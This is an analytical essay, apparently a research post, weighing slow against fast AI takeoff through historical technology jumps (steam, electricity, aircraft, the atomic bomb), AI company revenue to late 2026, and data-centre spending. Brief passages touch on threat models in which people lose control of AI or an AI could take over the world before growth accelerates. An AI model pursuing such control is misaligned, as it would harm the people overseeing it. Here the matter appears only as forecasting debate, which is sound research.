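AI Impacts did not record whether anyone had sold weaker versions first, but by a rough count, someone had in five of the ten events. Shipbuilders, bridge builders and telegraph companies had been selling smaller or shorter versions for years, and hospitals were already buying scanners that contained weaker superconductors. States paid for most of the work behind the other five: the pyramid, the gun, the missile, the bomb and the aeroplane, which was a modified bomber. So a large jump is possible without earlier customers, but in these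 cases someone else paid for most of it.

The researchers picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so they treat the frequency of jumps they found as a loose upper bound. Even in these trends, large robust jumps supplied only about 14% of the progress in an average trend. Grace wrote that jumps were still more common than she had previously thought.

Most of the jumps were in things that buyers care about only indirectly. The 16 trends that measured a single feature of a product, such as a ship's size, contained 32 of the 39 large jumps, while the six that measured how well a product did its main job contained none. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it never filled its holds and lost money for years. The first Atlantic cable took 16 hours to send 98 words and failed after about a month. Six trends is a small sample, but the pattern favours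 Christiano's premise that progress is gradual when designers aim for usefulness.

The size of a jump also depends on the trend researchers expect. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of the accelerating curve that warships seemed to follow.

Jumps often mark the start of faster progress. In 14 of the 15 trends that changed speed sharply, at least one of the changes coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before the 1987 jump and by 5.7 kelvin a year afterwards. Grace considers this pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds for AI, the growth rate of precursors would be a poor guide to progress after a jump.

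Technologies that people are already buying can also improve unevenly. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) cites a 2005 study by Sood and Tellis, which followed 14 technologies in four markets and found that they improved in steps separated by periods of little improvement. A firm can keep selling its product between steps, so uneven progress can coexist with a long period of profit.

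### Steam

Economists call steam, electricity and computing *general-purpose technologies*. These technologies keep improving for a long time, spread to most industries, and need many other changes before they produce their full benefits.

In 1760, Britain's steam engines had a total of about 5,000 horsepower and were typically used to pump water out of mines. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) estimated how much steam then added to the growth of British output per worker. It added the effect of workers having more engines and railways to work with to the effect of steam power and rail transport becoming cheaper to provide.

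| Period | Yearly cost of one horsepower at the end of the period | Steam's contribution to annual growth in output per worker (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | £20.40 | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | £20.40 | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | £13.40 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | £8.00 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | £4.00 | 0.21 |

Steam raised output per worker by about 1% in total over the 70 years to 1830, and by nearly 8% in the 20 years after 1850.

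Early steam engines burned too much coal to compete with water wheels in many places, and steam caught up with water power only in 1830. High-pressure engines needed much less coal, but they were not profitable in textile mills until the Lancashire boiler appeared in the early 1840s. By then, mill and mine owners had been paying for weaker engines for more than 70 years, which supports Christiano's claim that weaker versions sell first. But even perfect British national accounts would have shown almost no effect from steam in 1820.

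Railways had a faster effect. The first major line, the Liverpool and Manchester, opened in 1830, and by 1855 the railways were worth 30% of a year's British output. They account for 0.16 of the 0.20 points in the table for 1830 to 1850. An application that attracts enormous investment can therefore show up in national figures within about 20 years, even if the underlying technology is much older.

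Crafts did not count indirect benefits, such as factories becoming more productive by clustering in cities. He thought these were negligible before 1850 and possibly important afterwards, so including them would make the delay look longer. In 2003 he put the lag at about 80 years, while *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts 2004) dates the peak to about a hundred years after Watt's invention.

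Steam was also much too weak to pass Christiano's test, since it never added as much as 0.4 percentage points a year to growth. It is therefore evidence about whether sales or growth comes first, but not about takeoff itself.

### The electric dynamo

The dynamo, a machine that turns motion into electric current, took about half as long. Companies opened the first commercial generating stations in the early 1880s, and Crafts dates electricity's main boost to American growth about 40 years later.

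The economic historian Paul David used the slow spread of electricity to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity. According to David (1990), only 3% of American homes had electric light in 1899, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery. Both figures took roughly another two decades to reach 50%. By 1929, 45 years after a factory first used an electric motor, motors supplied about 78% of the power (Devine 1983).

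Much of the delay came from the buildings. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned all its machines through overhead shafts and belts. Replacing the engine with one large electric motor saved little. The bigger gains came from giving each machine its own motor, which let owners arrange the machines in the order of the work and put up lighter, single-storey buildings. But demolishing a good factory to do this made little sense, so many owners waited until they needed a new one.

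David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the marked acceleration of American manufacturing productivity after the First World War to factories designed around the dynamo. Later research attributes less to electricity. Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2015), in *A Vision of the Growth Process in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, found that American productivity growth between 1899 and 1941 was slower than economists had thought and came from many different innovations. This makes it harder to say how much of the growth came from electricity, but it does not imply that the growth came any earlier.

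Early versions of the dynamo, like those of the steam engine, earned money for decades. Electricity companies were selling light and power in the 1880s and 1890s, when hardly any of the benefit showed up in national productivity. An investor tracking those companies' sales would have seen the change coming long before an economist tracking total output.

### Aircraft

Aeroplanes had almost no commercial predecessors. Otto Lilienthal sold a few gliders in the 1890s, but nobody had a profitable business in heavier-than-air flight when the Wright brothers first flew a powered aeroplane in 1903. Their first flights covered only hundreds of feet.

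In 1919, John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew nonstop across the Atlantic in about 16 hours, averaging about four times the speed of the fastest ocean liner. AI Impacts measured this as a jump equal to 351 years of progress, at the previous rate, in the speed of carrying a military load across the ocean.

Grace explains how gradual progress produced such a large jump. The Wrights' first aeroplane could reach about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average speed of a liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic in 1903, it would have been only six years ahead of the trend. But an aeroplane's speed didn't matter for the crossing until it could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. Aeroplanes became faster every year before they could fly that far, so the first crossing added 16 years of improvement to the record at once.

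A nearly sufficient system can be worthless for a particular job. An aeroplane with a range of 1,500 miles can't carry anyone across the Atlantic, though it can drop bombs or deliver mail. Armies were the main buyers during the First World War, and their money paid for much of the improvement between 1903 and 1919. The aeroplanes that led to the crossing were therefore funded, but for reasons that had little to do with the Atlantic. The 1919 crossing also brought no immediate profit, and airlines did not sell regular tickets for transatlantic aeroplane flights until 1939.

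Aviation can look abrupt or gradual depending on where the record starts. In *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, a commenter reproduces a table that lists the Wright brothers as a plausible big jump. In airspeed records before 1976, AI Impacts found only one jump of more than ten years of progress at the previous rate, a 19-year jump by a jet aircraft in 1956. But its records start in 1903 with the Wrights' aeroplane, so they can't show how big a jump that aeroplane was.

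### The atomic bomb

Over roughly a thousand years before 1945, the best explosives went from about half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to about twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. AI Impacts estimates that this jump equaled roughly 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate.

The United States government built the atomic bomb in secret and spent about $23 billion on it in 2018 dollars. Selling weaker versions could not have funded the work, because a nuclear explosion needs a critical mass of material, and half that amount produces no explosion. Yudkowsky's reactor analogy relies on the same threshold. Commercial nuclear power came later, when in 1956 Britain opened Calder Hall, the first full-scale nuclear power station to supply a public grid.

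Grace suggests several possible reasons for the jump besides the threshold. Fission was a new source of energy, spending was far higher than on any earlier explosives research, and by the time physicists realized a bomb was possible, it was already worth building at enormous scale. The last reason matters most for Christiano's premise about investors. Nobody could have spent half as much on a bomb ten years earlier, because in 1935 nobody knew that uranium atoms could split.

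The jump was much smaller by other measures. AI Impacts found no clear evidence that early nuclear weapons destroyed more per dollar than ordinary bombs. Christiano thought a few more years and a few tens of billions of dollars would have made nuclear weapons significantly, but not vastly, more cost-effective. A comment in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* adds that the bomb's suddenness came partly from the need to learn how to produce uranium and plutonium in quantity, not only from physics.

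The atomic bomb is a clear counterexample to the claim that profitable versions of a technology always come first. It had no earlier customers, apparently because of the physics and the war rather than any mistake by investors. It also had little direct effect on world output, so growth statistics would have been a poor way to detect that someone had built one.

### European power before 1700

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who worked on the AI Impacts survey, uses colonial history to support his view that people could lose control of AI before growth accelerates. He notes that by 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans from ports and forts along the coasts of Africa and Asia. World economic growth had not yet accelerated. Historians usually date the start of the Industrial Revolution to about 1760, and Kokotajlo thinks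 world growth picked up around 1850.

The ships and guns that made this possible were lucrative for Europeans long before 1700, through trade in silver, spices and enslaved people. They also shifted power, but they did not noticeably raise world output, partly because much of what the conquerors gained was taken from other people.

The example is weaker as evidence about precursors. Sailing ships were not early versions of the steam engines and factories that later raised growth, and the conquests took two centuries. Kokotajlo also probably dates the outcome too early. In 1700, the Mughal and Qing empires still ruled most of India and China, and Europeans could do little to either on land. He warns against relying heavily on the analogy and says he takes Christiano's objection to it seriously. The example does show that a large shift in power can come well before a rise in world growth.

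### Which of these AI resembles

The historical cases are not a random sample. AI Impacts searched for jumps, which makes jumps look too common. Economists who study general-purpose technologies pick the ones that eventually transformed the economy, and people forget most products that sold modestly for 20 years and led to nothing, so long and profitable build-ups look too reliable.

AI companies already sell their systems to many industries, so AI is more like steam and electricity than the atomic bomb. In the University of Sussex's *AI's emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers*, Crafts, who died in 2023, called it "quite plausible" that AI would take time to raise productivity, as steam, electricity and computing had.

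But AI is software, so a company can give all its customers a better model on the same day, whereas each mill had to buy its own steam engine and then buy another to upgrade. A firm that has already reorganized its work around one model may be able to switch to the next with little effort. Kokotajlo reports a similar argument from Christiano, who expects AI products to have much shorter development cycles than earlier products, so that firms could deploy them in the months or years before much better versions arrive.

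Copying removes only part of the delay. Somebody still has to build the chips and data centres that run the copies, and the first reorganization may take as long as it did with electricity. AI also improves much faster than steam engines did, so even a short lag can keep most of its potential gains out of the output figures. Suppose that each year's AI could add three times as much to output as the previous year's, once everyone had learned to use it. If firms take five years to learn, the gains in the national accounts will be 1/243 of what the newest system could eventually deliver, compared with a third if they take one year. The ratio of the delay to the time it takes to build a much better system is therefore more informative than electricity's 40-year delay, but that ratio has no good historical precedent.

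Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, also doubts that the usual comparison with earlier technologies is enough. He expects general-purpose technologies to transform societies gradually and unevenly, but thinks AI could become a rarer, revolutionary technology if it ultimately replaces human labour. Steam and electricity needed people to work with them, so the economy could not change faster than workers learned the new methods.

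*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a safety plan from Google DeepMind, cites the AI Impacts results to support Christiano's view of crowded fields. It makes an exception for a shift to a new paradigm, which could bring a new set of problems and a different rate of progress. Fission was such a shift, and Byrnes's brain-like algorithm would be another.

Physicists learned that a nuclear weapon was possible only a few years before they built one, whereas companies have known for decades that human-level AI would be valuable and are already spending heavily to build it. A new algorithm that works at all should therefore attract money quickly, so a long period of neglect is unlikely. The time between the first useful version and the decisive one could also be shorter, because the chips and investors would already be available.

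## AI company revenue, 2021 to 2026

British steam engines earned money for about 70 years before they added much to national output. OpenAI and Anthropic have sold language models for only a few years, and together they already have annualized revenue of more than $100 billion. These sales are the most direct evidence on whether weaker AI systems can be lucrative, but the two sides of the takeoff debate disagree about how much they prove.

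### Run-rate revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic

Anthropic's figures are more reliable because it filed a prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. Its revenue was $41 million in 2023 and $386 million in 2024, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026). For 2025, *Anthropic Aktie* (2026), an article on a German investor site, gives quarterly sales multiplied by four. The run rates from December 2025 to May 2026 come from Anthropic's announcements, which Willison collected.

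Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) relies on one unnamed source for the July figure. Anthropic reported a run rate of about $81 billion as of October 31, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), but that figure comes from internal data that no outside party has verified.

OpenAI has postponed its share sale until 2027, so its recent figures come from leaks. Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) reports that OpenAI had a run rate of $40 billion in August, citing an internal message from co-founder Greg Brockman. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on September 29 that the run rate was nearly $70 billion, based on unnamed sources. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) gives a run rate of about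 $50 billion at the end of both September and November.

The lower figure is more plausible. OpenAI took in $10 billion from July to September, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). At a pace of $70 billion a year, it would have taken in $5.8 billion in September, leaving $4.2 billion for July and August together. That is a pace of about $25 billion a year, well below the one in Brockman's message.

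Ajeya Cotra's blog Planned Obsolescence gives the leading companies' combined revenue run rates for the end of 2024 and 2025. The figures come from Sage, which ran a forecasting survey she took part in. The 2025 total covers OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI.

| Date | Company | Run-rate revenue | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Anthropic | $41 million (booked in the year) | Company filing |
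| 2024 | Anthropic | $386 million (booked in the year) | Company filing |
| December 2024 | Leading companies combined | $4.5 billion, possibly $6.4 billion | Sage; higher figure from a friend of Cotra's |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | $1.5 billion | Quarterly sales times four |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | $5.5 billion | Quarterly sales times four |
| December 2025 | Anthropic | About $9 billion | Company statement |
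| December 2025 | OpenAI and xAI | About $21.5 billion | Sage's total of $30.5 billion, minus Anthropic |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Over $30 billion | Company statement |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | Over $47 billion | Company statement |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | Over $65 billion | Press report, one unnamed source |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | $40 billion | Press report of an internal message |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Nearly $70 billion | Press report, unnamed sources; probably too high |
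| September 2026 | OpenAI | About $50 billion | Press report |
| October 2026 | Anthropic | About $81 billion | Company filing |
| November 2026 | OpenAI | About $50 billion | Press report |

The latest figures add up to about $131 billion. The sum is approximate because, as Bloomberg notes, the two companies have historically calculated revenue differently.

### How earlier predictions did

Christiano's 2021 guess about Codex, OpenAI's programming model, implied revenue of about $320 million by 2026. OpenAI has since replaced the model, so a fair comparison would use revenue from the programming tools that followed.

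Those tools earn far more. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic's sales overtook OpenAI's in 2026 partly because of its coding tool, Claude Code. Grandhi's *Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test* (2026) also identifies Claude Code as the product driving customers' spending. If coding brought in just 1% of the $33.2 billion that Anthropic booked in the first nine months of 2026, it has already exceeded Christiano's guess. If it brought in a quarter, or $8.3 billion, Anthropic's coding revenue alone was 26 times his guess, and revenue from AI coding has grown nearly fourfold a year since 2021.

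His next forecast was more accurate. In 2023 he guessed that large general-purpose AI systems would earn about $1 billion that year and were on track for $10 billion within two to three years, if not sooner. Cotra puts 2025 revenue at close to $17 billion, so AI companies passed $10 billion within two years.

Christiano also thought that the technology of 2023 could earn $10 billion to $100 billion a year with no further progress. Nobody can check this, because customers moved to newer models. According to Grandhi, models less than six months old brought in over 80% of Anthropic's revenue from July to September 2026.

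In her first annual revenue forecast, in December 2024, Cotra predicted that the run rate would rise from $4.5 billion to about $17 billion in a year, but it reached $30.5 billion. She also overestimated how well AI systems would score on tests. She called this the reverse of the conventional wisdom, which is that people overestimate AI's usefulness and underestimate its test scores. Part of the revenue error may come from the starting figure. If the run rate was really $6.4 billion at the end of 2024, it grew 4.8-fold in 2025, not 6.8-fold.

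For December 2026, her median forecast was $110 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined, with a 20% chance of less than $60 billion and a 20% chance of more than $300 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic alone are already about a fifth above her median, so unless sales fall sharply in December, her median was again too low, though the result is well within her range. She described $110 billion as a roughly fivefold increase, but it is 3.6 times $30.5 billion, and a fivefold increase would be about $152 billion.

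### Christiano's Bayesian update

Christiano has argued, using Bayes' rule, that this growth should raise our confidence in a slow takeoff. How much it should do so depends on how much more likely the slow-takeoff view made this growth than the fast-takeoff view did.

On the slow view, AI revenue has to pass every level up to the trillions before takeoff, so it is certain to reach each one. On the fast view, takeoff could come when revenue is anywhere between $10 million and $10 trillion a year. Christiano spread the fast view's probability evenly on a log scale, so takeoff has a one-in-six chance of happening during each of the six tenfold increases in that range.

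Reaching $1 billion takes two of the six tenfold increases. Under the fast view, the probability of getting that far without a takeoff was 2/3, while under the slow view it was 1, so the observation favours the slow view by a factor of 3/2. Reaching $100 billion takes four of the six, which lowers the probability under the fast view to 1/3 and raises the factor to 3. If the fast view's range goes up to $100 trillion, as Christiano was willing to allow, there are seven tenfold increases, and the factor at $100 billion is 7/3.

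| Yearly AI revenue | Factor if the range ends at $10 trillion | Factor if it ends at $100 trillion | Confidence in the slow view, starting from 50% (first range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1.5 | 1.4 | 60% |
| $10 billion | 2 | 1.75 | 67% |
| $100 billion | 3 | 2.3 | 75% |
| $1 trillion | 6 | 3.5 | 86% |

Each factor includes the ones above it, so someone who had already shifted by a factor of 3/2 in 2023 should multiply by only a further factor of 2 at $100 billion.

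Annual revenue is now close to that level. Analysts expect Anthropic's revenue to reach $54.6 billion in 2026, according to *Anthropic Aktie*. Reuters' *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) cites a report that OpenAI expects its revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027, which implies about $35 billion in 2026. The two companies' 2026 revenue would total about $90 billion, for a factor of just under 3.

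Christiano acknowledged that revenue could never provide similar evidence for a fast takeoff. He compared the two views to those of Alice, who thinks the world will end at a fixed time, and Bob, who thinks it could end at any moment before then. Every day the world survives makes Bob's view less likely, and only the end of the world could be evidence for it. Christiano complained that believers in a fast takeoff, particularly Yudkowsky, would not acknowledge that the growth of AI was evidence against their view.

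### Byrnes's reply

Byrnes objected that he had never made the prediction Christiano was scoring. He doesn't count language models as precursors, so his belief in a fast takeoff implies nothing about how much they will earn. He compared that belief to the law of conservation of energy, which doesn't predict the half-life of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. It would be a mistake to treat the law as if it gave a probability spread evenly on a log scale over half-lives from a femtosecond to the lifetime of the universe, and then to count the measured value against it. To predict AI revenue, Byrnes would look at what the systems can do and how large their markets are.

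Christiano answered that a claim about takeoff speed does imply a limit on AI revenue, because the takeoff counts as slow if ordinary AI transforms the world first. In his view, Byrnes must therefore believe that ordinary AI will not do this, and some level of revenue has to count against that belief. Christiano allowed that all of the evidence might come between revenues of $1 trillion and $10 trillion, but he asked what principle would make $1 trillion possible and $10 trillion impossible.

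Byrnes suggested that AI might level off at about the importance of the internet, cars or the printing press. Christiano then asked how likely Byrnes thought it was to stop at each level, and whether he would learn nothing from AI reaching $10 billion or $100 billion. Byrnes later said he had spent a lot of time on the question, but he kept most of the details to himself.

Byrnes also thought some of the levels had never been in doubt. Translation is supposedly a $60 billion industry, and tourists were already using poor machine translation in the 1990s, so it would have been unreasonable to predict that AI would never earn $1 billion a year. The controversial prediction was that it would earn trillions. Christiano disagreed that the early levels were obvious, because he hadn't thought it clear in advance that a system trained to imitate human text could handle customer support or help software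 engineers.

The size of the update depends on where the fast view's range starts. If we take Byrnes's $60 billion as the bottom and keep $10 trillion as the top, the current $131 billion run rate favours the slow view by a factor of only about 1.2, and a $1 trillion run rate would favour it by 2.2. So Christiano's factor of 3 is too strong against Byrnes, but it is reasonable against someone who doubted in 2021 that language models would ever have many paying users.

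Treating revenue and model capabilities as separate evidence also risks counting the same evidence twice. Byrnes agreed that anyone surprised by what language models can do should change their mind about them, but he thought the revenue added little after that. He asked whether Christiano was mainly reacting to the useful things the models could do. Christiano replied that revenue was a reasonable indicator of how much they could automate, and that watching it grow was "a big deal". He had gone from 25% to 50% in his estimate of the chance that scaling up deep learning would soon lead to a transformation.

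### Growth on the fast side

The amount of AI revenue fits the profitability argument, but its fast growth is a problem for it. Takeoff is slow in the simple two-term model only if AI's output grows about threefold a year or less. Anthropic's revenue from July to September 2026 was about 12 times as high as a year earlier, and OpenAI's was nearly three times as high. The two companies compete for many of the same customers, so their combined revenue is more informative than either company's alone. It rose roughly 5.5-fold, from about $5 billion to $27 billion.

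If AI's output keeps growing at that rate, the simple model gives a fast takeoff. If people and AI are modestly complementary, as Christiano expects, the outcome would be close to the boundary.

Growth has slowed since the spring, however. Anthropic booked $4.73 billion in the first quarter of 2026 (Fortune, 2026), $11.56 billion in the second and $16.96 billion in the third (Financial Express, 2026, *Anthropic revised S-1*). Sales therefore rose by 144% and then by 47%, and the company returned to an operating loss (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Its run rate rose from $65 billion at the end of July to $81 billion at the end of October. At that pace, it would grow 2.4-fold over a full year. OpenAI's run rate did not grow in October and November, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its projections.

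Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus not to expect similar growth again, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). On average, analysts expect its revenue to be $126.9 billion in 2027. If they are right and OpenAI meets its target, the two companies' combined revenue will grow about 2.6-fold, slightly below the simple model's limit.

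The slowdown may not last. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames it on strong competing models and unpopular releases, and expects growth to pick up in the fourth quarter. He also describes recursive self-improvement as Anthropic's core business plan. If that works, revenue may grow faster than analysts expect.

Revenue can also understate the growth of AI's output when prices fall. Suppose people would charge $100 million for work that an AI's owner sells for $10 million. If the AI does three times as much work the next year at half the price, revenue rises by 50%, to $15 million, while the value of the work at human wages triples. Prices have been falling, with aggressive cuts by OpenAI in 2026, so revenue growth of 2.6-fold a year wouldn't show that AI's output was growing less than threefold.

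AI revenue is low relative to what the systems can do, which is another reason to lean towards a fast takeoff. One commenter argued that if you had told people in 2021 that widely available, general AI models would win a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad, they would have expected to know by now whether economic output would double over four years before it doubled over one year. When Christiano and Yudkowsky made their olympiad bet, Christiano said that losing might move him from a 30% to a 50% chance of a fast takeoff. He would take the loss as a sign that social obstacles and engineering effort were limiting takeoff more than gradual progress in machine learning.

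Another commenter replied that Yudkowsky's view implies far less revenue than AI companies have already earned. This commenter expected AI revenue to pass $1 trillion a year before AI could easily take over the world, and thought $10 trillion was plausible but unlikely. By Christiano's standard, a takeoff at $5 trillion would be fast, but much closer to his prediction than to a world where the decisive AI comes from an unknown laboratory.

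### Profit and value created

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying for the computing power that served customers, according to Grandhi. After research and other costs, it lost about four cents per dollar. OpenAI lost $10.9 billion on $10 billion of revenue in the third quarter, according to PYMNTS. Accounting charges for the rising value of convertible notes and similar instruments made up $94.3 billion of Anthropic's reported net loss of $104 billion over nine months, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

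This gives mixed support to Christiano's prediction of six months of "absurd profits". New models earn a lot in their first six months. Anthropic took in at least $13.6 billion in the third quarter from models less than six months old. Customers also switched to new models quickly, which is evidence against long deployment lags, at least among firms that already buy AI. But AI companies spend the revenue on the next model, leaving little profit.

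AI companies may create much more value than they collect in revenue. About 100 million people, or 8.5% of weekly users, pay for OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, and more than a billion use it for free. If it is worth $10 a month to each free user, they gain about $130 billion a year, roughly equal to the combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI now shows advertisements to recover some of this value.

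Business customers also seem to find the products useful. Anthropic's existing customers spend about nine times as much as they did a year earlier, according to Financial Express. Firms would rarely increase spending that much on a tool that didn't work, though some may still be experimenting, and Grandhi notes that many customers have no long-term contract and can cut back. Anthropic's claims about AI's total value deserve caution because the company is trying to sell its shares. Its prospectus cites an estimate by the research firm IDC that AI will have a cumulative economic impact of $22.5 trillion through 2031, and suggests that the real figure will be higher, according to Mint.

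Revenue also leaves out AI companies' use of their own models, which is heavy at Anthropic. The company says Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026, and that its average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. But the amount of code is a poor measure of the work's value.

### Sales between AI companies

Some AI revenue comes from other AI companies. Anthropic estimates that customers who violated its terms of service supplied 5 to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. It cut them off in August. According to Mint, these customers probably included other AI laboratories that were training models on Claude's answers. Such sales show that Claude is useful for making competing models, but not that it is spreading through the rest of the economy.

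Another 48% of revenue came through the online marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The final buyers there are mostly ordinary customers, but revenue is harder to compare because a company could count sales before or after the marketplace takes its share. If customers spend $10 billion on a company's models, 48% of it through a marketplace that keeps a fifth, the company could report either $10 billion or about $9 billion.

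The same cloud companies invest in Anthropic and sell it computing power. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that Amazon has invested at least $13 billion and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more, while Google has committed up to $40 billion. Anthropic has in turn promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon and about $114.5 billion with Google. Observer describes a further $26 billion share sale to business partners including Google, Microsoft, Broadcom and Nvidia. These investments don't count as revenue for Anthropic, so they don't inflate the figures in the table, but the money becomes revenue for the cloud companies when Anthropic spends it on computing power.

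Adding up revenue across the industry would therefore count some of it twice. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.9 billion on computing power. Adding its suppliers' revenue from those purchases to its own would give $25.2 billion, although its customers spent only $16.3 billion.

Christiano's alternative, measuring cost, avoids some of these problems because it includes the computing power a company uses for its own research. Revenue plus operating losses gives third-quarter costs of about $17.5 billion for Anthropic and $20.9 billion for OpenAI. Together they spent at an annual rate of $154 billion, about 40% more than their revenue over the same period. However, costs can rise just because investors are optimistic, so high costs are weaker evidence than high revenue that people find the systems useful.

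### Revenue as a share of world output

The combined run rate of $131 billion is about 0.11% of 2025 world output. It would have to grow about 76-fold to reach $10 trillion, the top of Christiano's fast range, and about 150-fold to reach $20 trillion.

So far revenue has been too small to affect the growth of world output much. The leading AI companies took in about $17 billion in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic should take in about $90 billion in 2026. If the whole $73 billion increase were new output, it would raise growth in 2026 by about 0.06 percentage points. Even if customers produced $5 of extra goods for every extra dollar they spent on AI, growth would rise by only 0.3 points, which is easy to miss when ordinary growth is about 3% and varies from year to year.

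This will remain true for some time, even if AI companies grow very quickly. If their revenue rose from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year, and all of it were new output, world growth would rise by about 0.8 points. By Christiano's calculation, such revenue would favour a slow takeoff by a factor of six, long before a doubling in world output could confirm it.

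## Investment, asset prices and national accounts

AI revenue is still too small to move world output much, but companies are spending enough on AI data centres to account for some of America's growth since 2025. Christiano predicts a run-up in growth from customers using AI, which this spending does not show. Building data centres can raise growth for years even if investors are only hoping for future revenue.

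### Capital spending

Capital spending is what companies pay for things that last several years, in this case mostly chips, servers and data centres. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, calculates that capital spending by Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet, which owns Google, totalled over $210 billion from July to September 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. That quarter's spending was also 84% of their 2024 total, which implies they spent about $250 billion that year. Tom's Hardware puts their 2025 spending at about $410 billion, and they plan to spend a total of $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026.

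The companies have said only that they will spend considerably more in 2027. Fitzgerald thinks a total of $1 trillion is likely. Bank of America estimates that the largest data-centre owners will spend up to $1.16 trillion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

| Year | Capital spending of the four companies | Revenue of the leading AI companies | Spending per dollar of revenue |
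|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About $250 billion | Under $6.4 billion | Over $39 |
| 2025 | About $410 billion | About $17 billion | $24 |
| 2026 | About $730 billion | About $90 billion | $8 |
| 2027 (expected) | About $1 trillion | About $232 billion | $4 |

The 2024 revenue figure is the highest estimate of the run rate at the end of that year, and the last two rows cover only OpenAI and Anthropic. The table's figures are only loosely related. Amazon's cloud division accounted for only about $51 billion of the company's $79 billion in third-quarter spending, and cloud customers use computers for much besides AI. But the four companies aren't the only ones building. SpaceX planned to invest $88 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which summarises a Financial Times report. In the podcast interview *Anthropic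 & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, Dylan Patel, founder of the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, puts total AI capital spending in 2026 at a little over $1 trillion.

In 2021 Christiano expected companies to invest hundreds of billions of dollars in AI and then trillions, and spending has followed that path so far. A sudden leap in research spending would have moved him towards Yudkowsky's view, but the increase looks more gradual. The four companies will have spent about $1.4 trillion in the three years before their first trillion-dollar year. Most of that paid for equipment rather than research, so the comparison is loose, but the spending does show that investors are not ignoring AI.

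This investment supports Christiano's third premise, that someone will pay for a weaker system before someone else pays for a stronger one. It is much weaker evidence that the weaker systems earn back their cost. Christiano expected companies to earn trillions as well as invest them, and earnings are still far behind investment.

### How data centres enter GDP

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of what a country produces in a year. Statisticians calculate it by adding up spending:

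GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

Statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP because the other categories include goods made abroad. Hannah Rubinton, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, explained this to ColoradoBiz with the example of a $500 sofa. If an American buys one from abroad, consumption and imports each rise by $500, and American GDP stays the same.

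Data centres work in the same way. Alphabet says about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, and 35% on data centres. Suppose a company spends $10 billion in those proportions, buying all the equipment abroad and everything else at home. Investment rises by $10 billion and imports by $6.5 billion, so GDP rises by $3.5 billion.

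In the real supply chain, American companies such as Nvidia design the chips, mostly Asian companies manufacture them, and firms in Asia, Mexico and the United States assemble the servers (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, 2026). AI-related products made up 23% of American imports in 2025, up from 15% in 2023, according to research cited in Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026).

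GDP calculations subtract imports, but most of the AI equipment imported in the third quarter of 2026 also appears in investment or in companies' inventories, which add to GDP. Buying a foreign server therefore doesn't reduce what Americans produce. Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) overlooks this when it concludes that AI investment is holding growth back, based on an estimate that AI equipment imports took about 1.5 percentage points off American growth that quarter.

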